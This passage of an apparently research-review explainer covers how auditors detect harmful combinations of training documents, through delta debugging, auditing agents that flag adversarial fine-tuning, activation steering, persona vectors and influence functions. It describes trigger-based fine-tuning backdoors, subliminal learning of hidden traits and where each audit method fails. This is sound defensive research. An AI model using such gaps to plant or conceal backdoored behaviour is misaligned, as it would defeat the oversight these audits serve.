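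Finding the cause of a failure among n items takes n² + 3n tests in the worst case, and at most 2 log₂ n in the best case, when one item causes the failure by itself. For a thousand documents, that is about a million training runs in the worst case and about 20 in the best. In one case study, Zeller and Hildebrandt reduced 95 user actions that crashed a web browser to three, and 896 lines of a web page to one. The two reductions took 139 tests and 35 minutes on the computers of the time.

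Training runs take much longer than 15 seconds, and their results are less certain. If each of the 16 verdicts in the example has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 56%. A single wrong verdict can send the search in the wrong direction, so the auditor has to repeat runs at every step. Delta debugging also allows a third verdict, "unresolved", which the auditor can use when the harm score is too noisy to judge.

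The method works poorly when harm accumulates across many documents. Suppose the auditor counts any rise above 3 points as harmful and applies the method to the thousand answers about medicines. With perfect measurements, the method would stop at a set of 101 answers, because removing any one of them would bring the rise down to 3 points, even though nothing distinguishes those 101 from the other 899.

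### Auditing agents with access to the trained model

All these designs work only if the auditor knows which behaviour to test for. One way to identify it is to have an AI agent read the documents, look for behaviours they might teach, and then question the trained model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested this on fine-tuning jobs like those that companies run for customers.

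Their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could view training examples one at a time, request a recursive summary of the dataset, and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It could also run Python code and a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. In a tailored version of the benchmark, it could rephrase or encode the requests to match something it had noticed in the data. At the end, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

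The researchers fine-tuned eight test models with known attacks and five on harmless data. A standard content filter passed most of the attack data, and many of the attacked models misbehaved only when a request took a particular form. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, more than 1,400 in all.

| Tools | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
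| Questions to the models only | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark only | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Training data, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 0.849 |
| Training data, questions and tailored benchmark | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Access to the trained model raised the detection rate from 23.1% to 56.2%, but only when the agent could use the data to design its tests. Adding simple questions to the data didn't help. Most of the attacked models looked fairly safe on the standard benchmark because its requests didn't take the form that triggered the harmful behaviour.

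AUROC, which measures overall ranking quality, was lower with all the tools than with the data alone. The more capable agent also gave some harmless jobs high scores, sometimes with good reason, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

The detection rates can also change greatly with the results of a few audits of harmless models. A false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits, and those audits covered only five harmless models. One set of tools detected 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 59.5% at 5%. False alarms matter in practice because attacks are presumably rare. If one job in 1,000 were an attack, then in 100,000 jobs an agent with the best detection rate would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

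When another agent reviewed ten audits and investigated further, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A basic audit cost about 1 dollar, while the average fine-tuning job cost 120 dollars, so ten audits add less than a tenth to the cost. These audits are cheap because the customer's job already produces the trained model. A delta-debugging search with 139 fine-tuning runs at 120 dollars each would cost nearly 17,000 dollars, not counting repeated runs.

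This study is weaker evidence about harmful combinations because most of the attacks left a pattern in the data that the agent could recognise and then test. The agent struggled most with subliminal learning, where the data contains no readable hint. It often detected that attack only because it suspected something else about the prompts and happened to ask similar questions. Claude Sonnet 4 also dates from 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

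### What a small model misses

Trials on a small model take much less computing, and small models often respond to data as large ones do. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten different bodies of text. The losses of a model with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of a model with 760 million, which took 175 times more computing to train. This held even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. For a model that took 370 times less computing to train than the large one, the correlation broke down on two of the six tests.

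Results from fine-tuning are also encouraging. Siboni and Rostami found that the effects of their sources correlated at 0.76 to 0.92 across models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Many of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found in a small model also appeared in models of other sizes and families.

But the overall correlation can be high even when a small model misranks the dataset that matters most. *DataDecide* (2025) used models of 14 sizes, trained on 25 text datasets, to measure how often small models correctly predict which of two datasets is better for a large one. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) re-examined these models and found that the share of correct predictions never guaranteed a choice within one percentage point of the best. Similarly, if a small model orders 24 of 25 datasets correctly by harm but ranks the most harmful one as the safest, it still gets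 276 of the 300 pairs right, or 92%.

Small trial models may miss interactions between documents. To combine the clinic pages, a model has to join two facts from separate documents. Models with 13 billion parameters failed to do this in Hu and colleagues' experiments. In a two-by-two test, a small trial model might score 2%, 3%, 3% and 4% in the four conditions, while the large model scores 40% in the last condition. Khaddaj and colleagues compared losses on whole bodies of text, and a difference like this would barely affect those losses.

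*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) gives another reason for caution, reporting that the same two datasets can be complementary in one model but neutral or conflicting in another. That conclusion comes from fine-tuning ten models on each of ten datasets separately, which shows how similar the datasets' effects are but doesn't directly measure how they interact.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that small models predict large models' results more reliably when they are trained with a very low learning rate. This could be bad advice for an auditor looking for interactions between documents. Documents interact partly because training on one changes the model's parameters, which changes the effect of training on the next. If the parameters barely move, the documents' combined effect is closer to the sum of their separate effects, and an interaction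 that would appear in full training may not appear in the trial.

### What a trial on part of the data misses

A trial on part of the data can miss a combination. A random tenth of a collection contains both clinic pages only 1% of the time. Harm that accumulates also shrinks with the sample. A tenth of the thousand answers about medicines raises the harm score by 3 points instead of 30.

A set of documents may cause harm only in combination with something the model learned earlier. In the Ducky experiment, the harm appeared only when a model that had already been trained on the documents about Ducky was fine-tuned on the rubber-duck questions and answers. A company would have found nothing wrong if it had tried out the questions and answers on a fresh model, or if it had tested the Ducky-trained model before fine-tuning. Trial runs should therefore start from the exact model that the developer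 plans to fine-tune, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

A trial fine-tuning set can fail to bring out a behaviour that the real one would, even if the two sets are similar. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on the alien documents to show an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead of quantum mechanics, at most 10% of its answers referred to conquering humanity. A developer can't try every fine-tuning set that customers might later use, but can test the model with prompts, which takes less compute. Instructing the models to adopt the first behaviour, with no further training, brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers. The same instructions had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

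## Can a model's internal activations reveal the joint effect?

Trial runs are expensive because each one requires training a model. An auditor can instead run the candidate documents through an existing model, without training it on them, and look for harmful patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. With other methods, auditors do use trial runs, and look inside the resulting models for behaviour that nobody thought to test.

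### Adding the average document

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a cheap imitation of fine-tuning. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with its own activations. The model first reads each of the n candidate documents. At every layer l, the researchers record the activations hᵢ(l) on the last token of document i and take the average:

h̄(l) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(l)

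They then ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is. While it answers, they add a multiple α of this average to its activations a(l) at every layer:

ã(l) = a(l) + α h̄(l)

Finally, they score the answers:

predicted harm score = average over test questions x of Φ(answer to x, given with ã in place of a)

For a preference, Φ is 1 if the answer names the animal, person or place in question and 0 if it doesn't. The model's parameters never change.

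The researchers tested the method by building four datasets that could pass on a liking for pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City through subliminal learning. People and language models had screened out anything that seemed related to the target. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and compared the results with the predictions.

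| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third is in the right direction but 76 points too low, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the method predicted 23.2% for pandas, but the actual figure was 63.4%.

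The method also missed an effect of ordinary data. It predicted that comparison datasets without a hidden preference would cause no notable change, but training on one of them cut the New York rate from 75.8% to 0.8%.

The test is weaker than it looks because of how α was chosen. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. According to an appendix, the rule was to use the largest α that kept the model coherent while bringing out as much of the behaviour as possible. An auditor could follow that rule without knowing how training would turn out. But an α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so choosing the highest rate can't give a result below the starting rate. The method therefore couldn't have predicted the fall for New York. It also couldn't have come close to 98% for Reagan. In a separate test, the Reagan rate peaked at about 20% with an α of 2, and at 3 the model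 began to produce repetitive nonsense.

The researchers also measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. The rate started at 40.75%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions that didn't discuss safety raised it to 44.85%, while the method predicted 52.1%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions that did discuss safety raised it to 41.85%, while the method predicted 47.25%. The method correctly predicted which dataset would raise the rate more, but the predicted rises were nearly three and six times too large. The 1.1-point rise could also be due to chance, given how much harm scores vary between training runs.

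For the instructions that discussed safety, subtracting twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 48%, slightly more than adding it did. This is odd because, if the average pointed towards what training would teach, subtracting it should have had the opposite effect. Random vectors lowered the rate to about 36%, so not every disturbance makes the model less safe, but the subtraction result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. The other instruction set gave a less surprising result, with almost no change after subtraction.

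### Were the text checks a fair comparison?

Wang and colleagues report that a keyword search and a review by OpenAI's GPT-4o found nothing in any of the preference datasets, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o about subliminal learning and which preference to look for.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers had already screened the datasets for keywords and meaning, which removed most of what such checks could catch. Their prompt also asked GPT-4o to score one response at a time. This is single-document review, which gives the reviewer no chance to notice a pattern across responses. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the GPT-5.6 models that did fairly well on Ye and colleagues' datasets, though those models read whole datasets and chose from a list of possible effects.

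The method took roughly 75% to 90% less time than fine-tuning. On one processor, predictions for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they took about 700 seconds, compared with 5,643 to 7,371. The saving was less than two hours of computing in each case, so for a fine-tuning set this small, most auditors would do better to train the model and observe the result.

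### What the average leaves out

An average is a sum of single-document terms, divided by the number of documents. Averaging works well for detecting accumulation because it can reveal a lean across many documents that is undetectable in any one of them, as in the earlier calculation about owls.

All the preference datasets lean this way, because a model with the preference wrote every document. That may be why the method needs so few documents. With an α of 1, it predicted 15.6% for Reagan from four documents and 16.6% from 256.

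But the model that reached 98.4% had trained on 8,747 documents, and the average doesn't show how many documents went into it. A hundred of the invented answers about medicines would have nearly the same average as all thousand, though they raise the harm score by 3 points instead of 30. In principle α could represent the amount of training, but the researchers chose it by looking at the model's answers.

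Dilution causes the reverse problem. If the thousand answers are part of a collection of a million documents, their contribution to the average shrinks by a factor of a thousand, even though in the example they do the same damage whatever else is in the collection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of biased and normal documents would be harder and leave it to future work.

No term in the average depends on both clinic pages. The model reads the dosage list without having seen the style guide, so its activations can't reflect the guide's statement about the unit.

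The prediction isn't strictly additive, because a model can respond to the sum of two vectors in a way it doesn't respond to either alone. But that response would come from how the original model reacts to the combined vector, not from one document changing what the model learns from another.

An auditor could try to fix this by putting both pages in one prompt and comparing the activations with those from reading each page separately. If the model connects the pages, the combined activations should differ from the sum of the separate ones. But each pair needs its own prompt, and a large collection has far too many pairs to test them all.

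### Persona vectors

A plain average of activations mixes everything the documents have in common, including their topic and format. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025, isolate one trait at a time.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe how to compute a persona vector. For a trait such as sycophancy, the auditor collects responses that show the trait and responses that show its opposite. The persona vector is the model's average activation on the first set minus its average activation on the second. Each layer gives a different vector, and the auditor keeps the one that steers the model most strongly on new questions.

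To score a fine-tuning set, the auditor compares each response in it with the response the model would have given to the same prompt:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨hᵢ − gᵢ, v⟩

Here hᵢ denotes the activations on the dataset's response, gᵢ denotes the activations on the model's own response, and v is the persona vector. A positive score suggests that training will strengthen the trait. Subtracting gᵢ removes much of the effect of the prompt's topic. The score is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure, because many harmless datasets may also have slightly positive scores.

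*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in pretraining, and that vectors taken from early versions of a model still steer the finished chat model. A developer may therefore be able to reuse vectors instead of computing new ones for every version.

Liu and colleagues checked whether training a model on one value has larger side effects on values with similar vectors. They trained four models, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, to follow one value at a time. They used 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and measured how training on each one changed the model's adherence to 66 values.

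The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so activations add useful information. No method of this type could have scored much above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions while training effects can differ. For example, training a model to be honest might make it more cautious even if training it to be cautious doesn't make it more honest. A correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the variation unexplained, so these methods can help an auditor choose which side effects to test for, but they aren't accurate enough to approve a dataset.

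The test also concerned vectors for whole values, built from generic examples, so it is only indirect evidence about the dataset score above.

The persona score is strictly additive, with each document contributing one number regardless of what the others contain. The earlier contradiction with two dosage lists and two style guides therefore applies in full. An auditor also has to choose the trait in advance, and is unlikely to choose "recommends the wrong dose of one medicine".

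Liu and colleagues have one result about combinations. When they trained models on several values at once, the similarity of the values' persona vectors correlated significantly with how well the models withstood adversarial prompts. An auditor can compute this measure before training, but it requires comparing every pair, which is practical for a few dozen values and much less so for a million documents.

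### Letting the data suggest the concepts

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, has developed a method that doesn't need a list of traits. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response.

They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many "features". Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as refusals or bold text. Features that tend to be active together form a group. For preference pair i and feature group m, the method calculates

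uᵢₘ = (share of the group's features active on the preferred response) − (share active on the rejected response)

If a group has ten features, with five active on the preferred response and two on the rejected one, u is 0.3. The method also sorts the preference pairs into clusters with similar content. For each cluster k, it then calculates

Δₖₘ = (average uᵢₘ inside cluster k) − (average uᵢₘ outside it)

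A large positive value means the data rewards concept m particularly strongly in that cluster. The subtraction matters because preferred responses may activate more features in every cluster, for instance if they are longer.

The researchers tried this on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it to check the predictions. For concepts across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much features changed (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to a particular type of prompt, they explained 58%. Some of these prompt types make up only about 0.1% of the data.

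These results are impressive for a method that makes its predictions before training, but the test was an easy one. The researchers sampled the model's responses to prompts from Dolci itself, and side effects tend to be strongest on prompts similar to the training data. They also predicted changes in features rather than rates of harmful behaviour.

The specific findings are more useful to an auditor. Some preferred responses went along with harmful requests presented as fiction, and after training the model refused fewer harmful requests. Other preferred responses praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes a cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die from the smell. The trained model wrote such scenes enthusiastically, a behaviour that probably no one would think to test for.

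Goodfire also planted a known problem by adding goblins to some of the responses, and the model then mentioned them in about half of its answers. The company says its method found the problem and removed it. This is a reasonable check that the method works at all, but someone reading the responses could also have spotted the goblins.

### Concepts that occur together

Bhalla and colleagues are explicit about the additive assumption behind their work. They model the effect of training as

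log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σⱼ log cⱼ(x, y) + constant

where π₀ and π* are the probabilities of response y to prompt x before and after training. The term cⱼ measures how strongly the response shows concept j, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Each concept adds its own amount to the log probability. This is accumulation again, and it holds only if the concepts are independent.

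They report that their attempts to change what the model learns fail mainly where this assumption doesn't hold. Flattery about physics, for instance, combines a topic with a way of responding. When they tried to prevent four such behaviours, their best interventions reduced the behaviours on average, but only the drop in invented web links was statistically significant.

The analysis by kind of prompt includes a term for two things occurring together, such as a physics question and a flattering response. But both must be in the same document, so the analysis would miss the clinic pages.

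Removing only the documents that openly display a behaviour may not stop a model from learning it. In the fan fiction case, the researchers filtered out the examples they could match by their wording, but the trained model still became somewhat more willing to write such stories. They suspect that other examples strengthened a related tendency the model had already learned from a much larger group of documents in an earlier fine-tuning stage.

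### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Unlike the fan-fiction examples, the documents in subliminal learning may have nothing in common that a person could recognise. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to find the hidden trait from changes in a model's parameters instead of its activations. Their method needs several trial runs.

One teacher model generates datasets for m different tasks. The researchers train a fresh copy of the same base model on each, and record the change in its parameters, Δⱼ. They reason that different tasks call for different skills, in varying amounts, while the teacher's trait finds its way into every dataset to about the same degree. The trait should therefore be the most consistent part of the changes, even if it is a small part. Their estimate of its direction is

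û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the changes vary between datasets. If the components vary independently, applying S⁻¹ simply divides each component of the average by its variance.

In an invented example with three datasets, the components for a useful skill are 10, 2 and 6, and those for the trait are 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9. The skill's average is 6 and the trait's is 1, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. But the skill's variance is 10.67 and the trait's is 0.005, so dividing each average by its variance gives 0.56 for the skill and 200 for the trait.

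The researchers tested this with ten tasks, including lists of numbers, colour names, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. The teachers were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a system prompt telling them to love one of nine animals. For each task, the researchers estimated the trait's direction from the other nine tasks and removed that component from the tenth model's update. The model lost its preference for the animal and kept its performance on the task. (They had no suitable measure of performance for the coding task.)

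Removing a direction doesn't reveal what it means, so the researchers multiplied the update's component along û by 1 − α and increased α up to 10. When α was between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France, so they could identify the trait without guessing it first. At higher values, the output became incoherent.

It isn't obvious why this works, because any α above 1 reverses the component, which might be expected to make the model avoid the animal. As with the subtraction in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the size of the change seems to matter more than its direction, so an auditor should be cautious about any simple interpretation of the result.

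The method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues therefore call it a screening procedure. They tested it on only one model, fine-tuned the model through small add-ons, and used the same system prompt for every task.

Since each trial run trains on a whole dataset, its update includes any interaction between the documents in it. The next step discards most of these interactions. If the two clinic pages are together in only one of nine datasets, they change one update out of nine, and the method treats that change as specific to the task. If they are in different datasets, no run includes both. The method is well suited to a company that buys a lot of text generated by one model it doesn't trust, but web pages have no common teacher whose trait could show up in every batch.

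### Looking inside a model before and after training

An auditor who has done a trial training run can also compare the trained model's activations with the original model's on the same text. The trained model has learned from all the documents together, so the difference includes the effects of their interactions, which activation averages taken before training do not.

Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in such differences. These traces could suggest behaviours to test. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models with deliberately planted behaviours, reports that how easily such tools reveal a behaviour depends strongly on how the model was trained. It also reports that when sparse autoencoders were tried on small models with 50 general prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour, the results were so noisy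 that little useful signal remained.

Auditors can also have the model describe what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains add-ons to do this, using models with known planted behaviours, such as adding spelling mistakes when a user asks for corrections. Other tools examine only the changed parameters. Ye and colleagues note that these tools can identify behaviours learned from data the auditor never sees, which would help an outside auditor when a company won't share its documents.

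All these tools work better when every document pushes the model in the same direction, as in the cities experiment, where the change showed up even on unrelated text. Teaching the model a wrong dose for one medicine would probably not cause a detectable change on unrelated text. The auditor would have to compare activations on a question about that medicine, and an auditor who thought of that question could just read the model's answer.

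The comparison could still help when the auditor already suspects two sources. In a two-by-two test, the auditor can apply the interaction formula to activations on the same prompt as well as to harm scores. This might reveal that the two sources affect each other inside the model even if the harm score hasn't changed.

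## Once a harm appears, how can it be traced to a combination of documents?

Suppose a test shows that a trained model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and an auditor needs to find which documents caused this. Delta debugging can find them by repeatedly retraining the model, but for a thousand documents that could take about a million runs. Influence estimates narrow the search with much less computation, because many need only the finished model and its training documents.

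### Estimating the effect of removing documents

Let f(θ) measure the harm from a model with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters after training on all N documents. Heo and colleagues define the influence of a group S as the change in f if the developer removed S and retrained:

influence of S = f(parameters trained without S) − f(θ̂)

For the two clinic pages, this is 2 − 40 = −38 points. The estimates need a measure that changes smoothly with the parameters, so an auditor would use something like the log probability of the dangerous answer instead of a count of bad answers.

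The standard estimate replaces retraining with two straight-line approximations, one for the parameters and one for f. At the end of training, the gradients of all the documents' losses cancel out. Removing document i upsets that balance, and the parameters move by about

dᵢ = (1/N) H⁻¹ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of document i's loss. H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters in place and dᵢ is small.

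Suppose a model with a single parameter learns the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. Removing it lowers the average to 4, a shift of −1. If the loss is half the squared distance, H is 1 and g is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula gives a shift of −0.9.

Multiplying the shift by the slope of f gives the estimated change in harm, ∇f · dᵢ. The estimate for a group is the sum

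Σᵢ ∇f · dᵢ

This is cheap, but each document's score takes no account of the others in the group.

### A harm that the sum misses

Suppose the harm is the product of two parameters, f = θ₁θ₂. In the clinic case, θ₁ could be how strongly the model links the dosage figures to "our standard unit", and θ₂ how strongly it equates that unit with the milligram. Both start at 0. Document A raises θ₁ by 1, and document B raises θ₂ by 1. Either document alone leaves the harm at 0, but together they raise it to 1.

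The slope of f along θ₁ is θ₂, and the slope along θ₂ is θ₁. Both are zero at the start, so each document has an estimated influence of exactly zero, and so does the pair.

Heo and colleagues fix this by including the curvature of f. For any small shift d in the parameters,

f(θ + d) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f · d + ½ dᵀ H_f d

where H_f records how the slope of f changes as the parameters move. If d is the sum of the documents' separate shifts, the estimate becomes

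Σᵢ ∇f · dᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢᵀ H_f dⱼ

The double sum counts each document's pairing with itself once and each pair of different documents twice. The factor of ½ cancels the double counting, so two different documents A and B contribute d_Aᵀ H_f d_B. This estimates their interaction, as defined at the start.

In the example, d_A = (1, 0) and d_B = (0, 1). H_f has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, because each parameter affects only the slope along the other. The slopes and the self-pairings contribute nothing, while AB and BA contribute 1 each, so the estimate is ½(1 + 1) = 1. The estimate is exact because a product of two parameters has no terms above second order.

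That calculation forecasts the effect of adding two documents. An auditor tracing a known harm instead starts from a model that has already learned it, where both parameters and both slopes are 1. The next table compares the two situations and adds a case where the documents are redundant.

| Harm | Change | Sum of single estimates | With the pairwise term | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁θ₂ | add both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
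| θ₁θ₂ | remove both | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₁θ₂ (redundant) | add both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₁θ₂ (redundant) | remove both | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The harm from the clinic pages is easier to trace than to predict. Once the model has learned the dangerous dose, removing either page would nearly eliminate the error, so both pages should get high scores even from the simple sum, although the sum counts the same harm twice. This scoring misses redundant documents, because each copy of a duplicated error scores zero.

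### Earlier work on groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the simple sum on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of related examples, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained a model without each group in turn. The sums ranked the groups' effects well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually underestimated their size.

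The example of the ten numbers illustrates one reason for the underestimates. Removing five of the numbers shifts the average twice as far as the formula predicts, because the formula still divides by ten when only five numbers are left.

All the models in these tests were logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers. Koh and colleagues also found that good rankings aren't guaranteed. On artificial data, the predicted effect of a group could have the wrong sign, and they showed that it can be zero when the real effect is large. When they grouped real examples by the crowdworker who wrote them, the correlation between predicted effects and those measured by retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, which is encouraging for auditors trying to trace a harm to a source.

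*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) improves the estimate of how far the parameters move. For a group that makes up a share p of the training data, the method divides the simple estimate by 1 − p, then adds a correction that depends on how the group's curvature differs from the average. For the single number 14, p is 0.1, so the division changes the estimate from −0.9 to −0.9/0.9 = −1, which is exactly right.

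With logistic regression on handwritten digits, correcting the original estimate improved its correlation with the results of retraining by more than 55% when half the training examples were removed. On a small neural network, neither the original estimate nor the corrected one had a significant correlation with the results of retraining.

Documents can interact because training on one changes what the model learns from another, or because the model's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters. Basu and colleagues correct for the first kind of interaction. The pairwise term used by Heo and colleagues corrects only for the second, since it still adds up the parameter shifts that each document causes separately. Heo and colleagues chose it partly because a neural network's parameters may not change smoothly as documents gain or lose weight in training, which makes Basu and colleagues'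 correction unstable.

### Tests against retraining

Heo and colleagues compared their estimate with actual retraining on six dataset-model pairs. In four, the model classified digits, clothing or other small images. In the other two, a network predicted numerical values from data on concrete and Parkinson's disease. For each pair, they picked 50 training examples at random and grouped each with the examples on which the model gave the most similar outputs. Each group had 400 examples, or 100 for the small concrete dataset. They then retrained the model without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

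The simple sum's rank correlation with retraining ranged from strong on digits to almost zero on the harder pairs. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation on all six pairs, with a gain of up to 0.67. Also adding Basu and colleagues' correction either changed the results little or made them much worse.

The simple sum failed here but did very well for Koh and colleagues, who used linear models. Their largest groups were also a hundred times the size of their smallest, which probably made the groups easier to rank, whereas Heo and colleagues' groups were all the same size within each dataset.

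All six models are small, and none is a language model. The digit network has only about 109,000 parameters. The groups consisted of similar examples, which tend to be redundant, so the tests are better evidence about redundancy than about documents that complete each other. They also measured average loss rather than a specific harmful behaviour.

For the neural networks, Heo and colleagues treated H_f as block-diagonal, ignoring curvature between different blocks of parameters. This shortcut could matter even more for the clinic pages. If θ₁ and θ₂ were in different blocks, the estimate for the product example would fall from 1 back to 0.

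### Choosing data for a language model

Heo and colleagues tested their method differently on Llama-3.1-8B, because retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without each of many groups would take far more computation. For each of seven tasks, they used the estimate to select the 13,534 examples expected to help most from about 270,000 instructions with answers. They chose the examples one at a time, and the pairwise term penalised candidates that overlapped with earlier choices. They then fine-tuned the model on each selection.

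| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | School maths | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 | 75.8 |
| Highest single influences | 57.3 | 19.4 | 76.9 |
| With the pairwise term | 66.9 | 52.7 | 79.9 |
| Most similar internal representations | 61.1 | 58.4 | 57.6 |

Choosing examples by influence without the pairwise term did worse on average than choosing at random, but adding the term made the method the best of the six tested on five of the seven tasks. The term added little computing time, since both versions took about 31 GPU-hours and choosing the examples one at a time added about 50 seconds per task.

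This is probably because the highest-scoring examples resemble each other. When Heo and colleagues repeated the exercise with digits, small selections based on the simple scores contained just a few of the ten digits.

This is good evidence that the pairwise term captures redundancy in a fairly large model, but much weaker evidence about tracing, because nobody checked whether the estimated influence of any particular group was correct.

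### Learning from many training runs

An auditor can fit a formula to the results of many training runs, as Ilyas and colleagues did with their additive datamodels, instead of calculating influence from one model.

In the product example, an additive formula can flag both documents as possible causes of the harm, though it can't show that they work together. Document A adds 1 to the harm when B is present and nothing when B is absent. If each training set is a random half of the collection, B is present half the time, so A gets a weight of ½. By the same reasoning, so does B.

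Each document's weight shrinks quickly as the harm requires more documents. If the harm requires ten at once, each gets a weight of only 1/512, because the other nine all appear together in only about one in 512 random halves of the collection. Smaller training sets reduce the weights further, and with random tenths of the collection, even the pair's weights fall to 0.1.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to choose a different set of training images to remove for each test image. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the classifier mislabel the test image. An auditor could use a similar search to estimate how many documents a developer must remove to stop a harmful answer.

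Order needs a different kind of model. Guu and colleagues predict the loss on a test example after each training step t:

Lₜ = α Lₜ₋₁ + β

Here α and β depend on the examples in that step. The formula was fitted to 20 fine-tuning runs of language models with about 3 billion parameters and tested on ten more. The rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses was about 0.89 on two tasks when fine-tuning changed only a small part of the model. It was between 0.38 and 0.81 when fine-tuning changed the whole model.

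The formula handles redundancy well, but it can't represent the product example. The harm is 0 both before and after document A is added, so nothing in the formula reflects that A was added, and it still predicts 0 after B.

### Recovering the combinations themselves

Heidari and colleagues fit a formula that can represent combinations of any size. Let zⱼ be 1 if group j is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Their simplest version is

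v(z) = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼ zⱼ)

which is a sum of R products, with two numbers per group in each product. A harm that needs documents 1, 2 and 3 together is just z₁z₂z₃, a single product. The formula stays short however many documents the harm needs, as long as there are only a few distinct combinations.

The artificial reasoning task had 24 groups of training data, and the researchers trained on 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible training sets. The normalised prediction error was 0.087 for this formula, 0.669 for a purely additive one, and 0.348 for one with a term for every pair. In a version with 12 groups, a related formula became much better than the alternatives at identifying useful triples as the number of runs grew.

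For a language model fine-tuned to classify news articles, though, simpler formulas did better overall. An auditor would also have to pay about $123,000 for 1,024 training runs, assuming $120 each, the average cost of the fine-tuning jobs in the study of auditing agents. The result would identify groups of documents rather than individual ones.

*ProxySPEX* also starts from random subsets, but it fits decision trees to the outcomes and extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and that a strong interaction among several items usually comes with strong effects among fewer of them.

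The product example satisfies the second assumption because each document gets a weight of its own, but parity does not satisfy it. If the harm appears when exactly one of two documents, A and B, is present, then A adds 1 when B is absent and subtracts 1 when B is present. Over random halves, A's average effect is zero, as is B's, so neither document's weight reflects the pair.

The evidence for the assumption comes mostly from hiding parts of a model's input. In two such tests, removing one item from a strong interaction left another strong interaction more than 80% of the time. Nobody knows whether training documents follow the same pattern. Testing them takes far more computation, because leaving out some documents requires a training run, while hiding some words in a prompt requires only one pass through a model. The input tests used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n measurements for n items. For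 1,000 documents, that would be roughly 20,000 to 80,000 training runs.

### Methods built for language models

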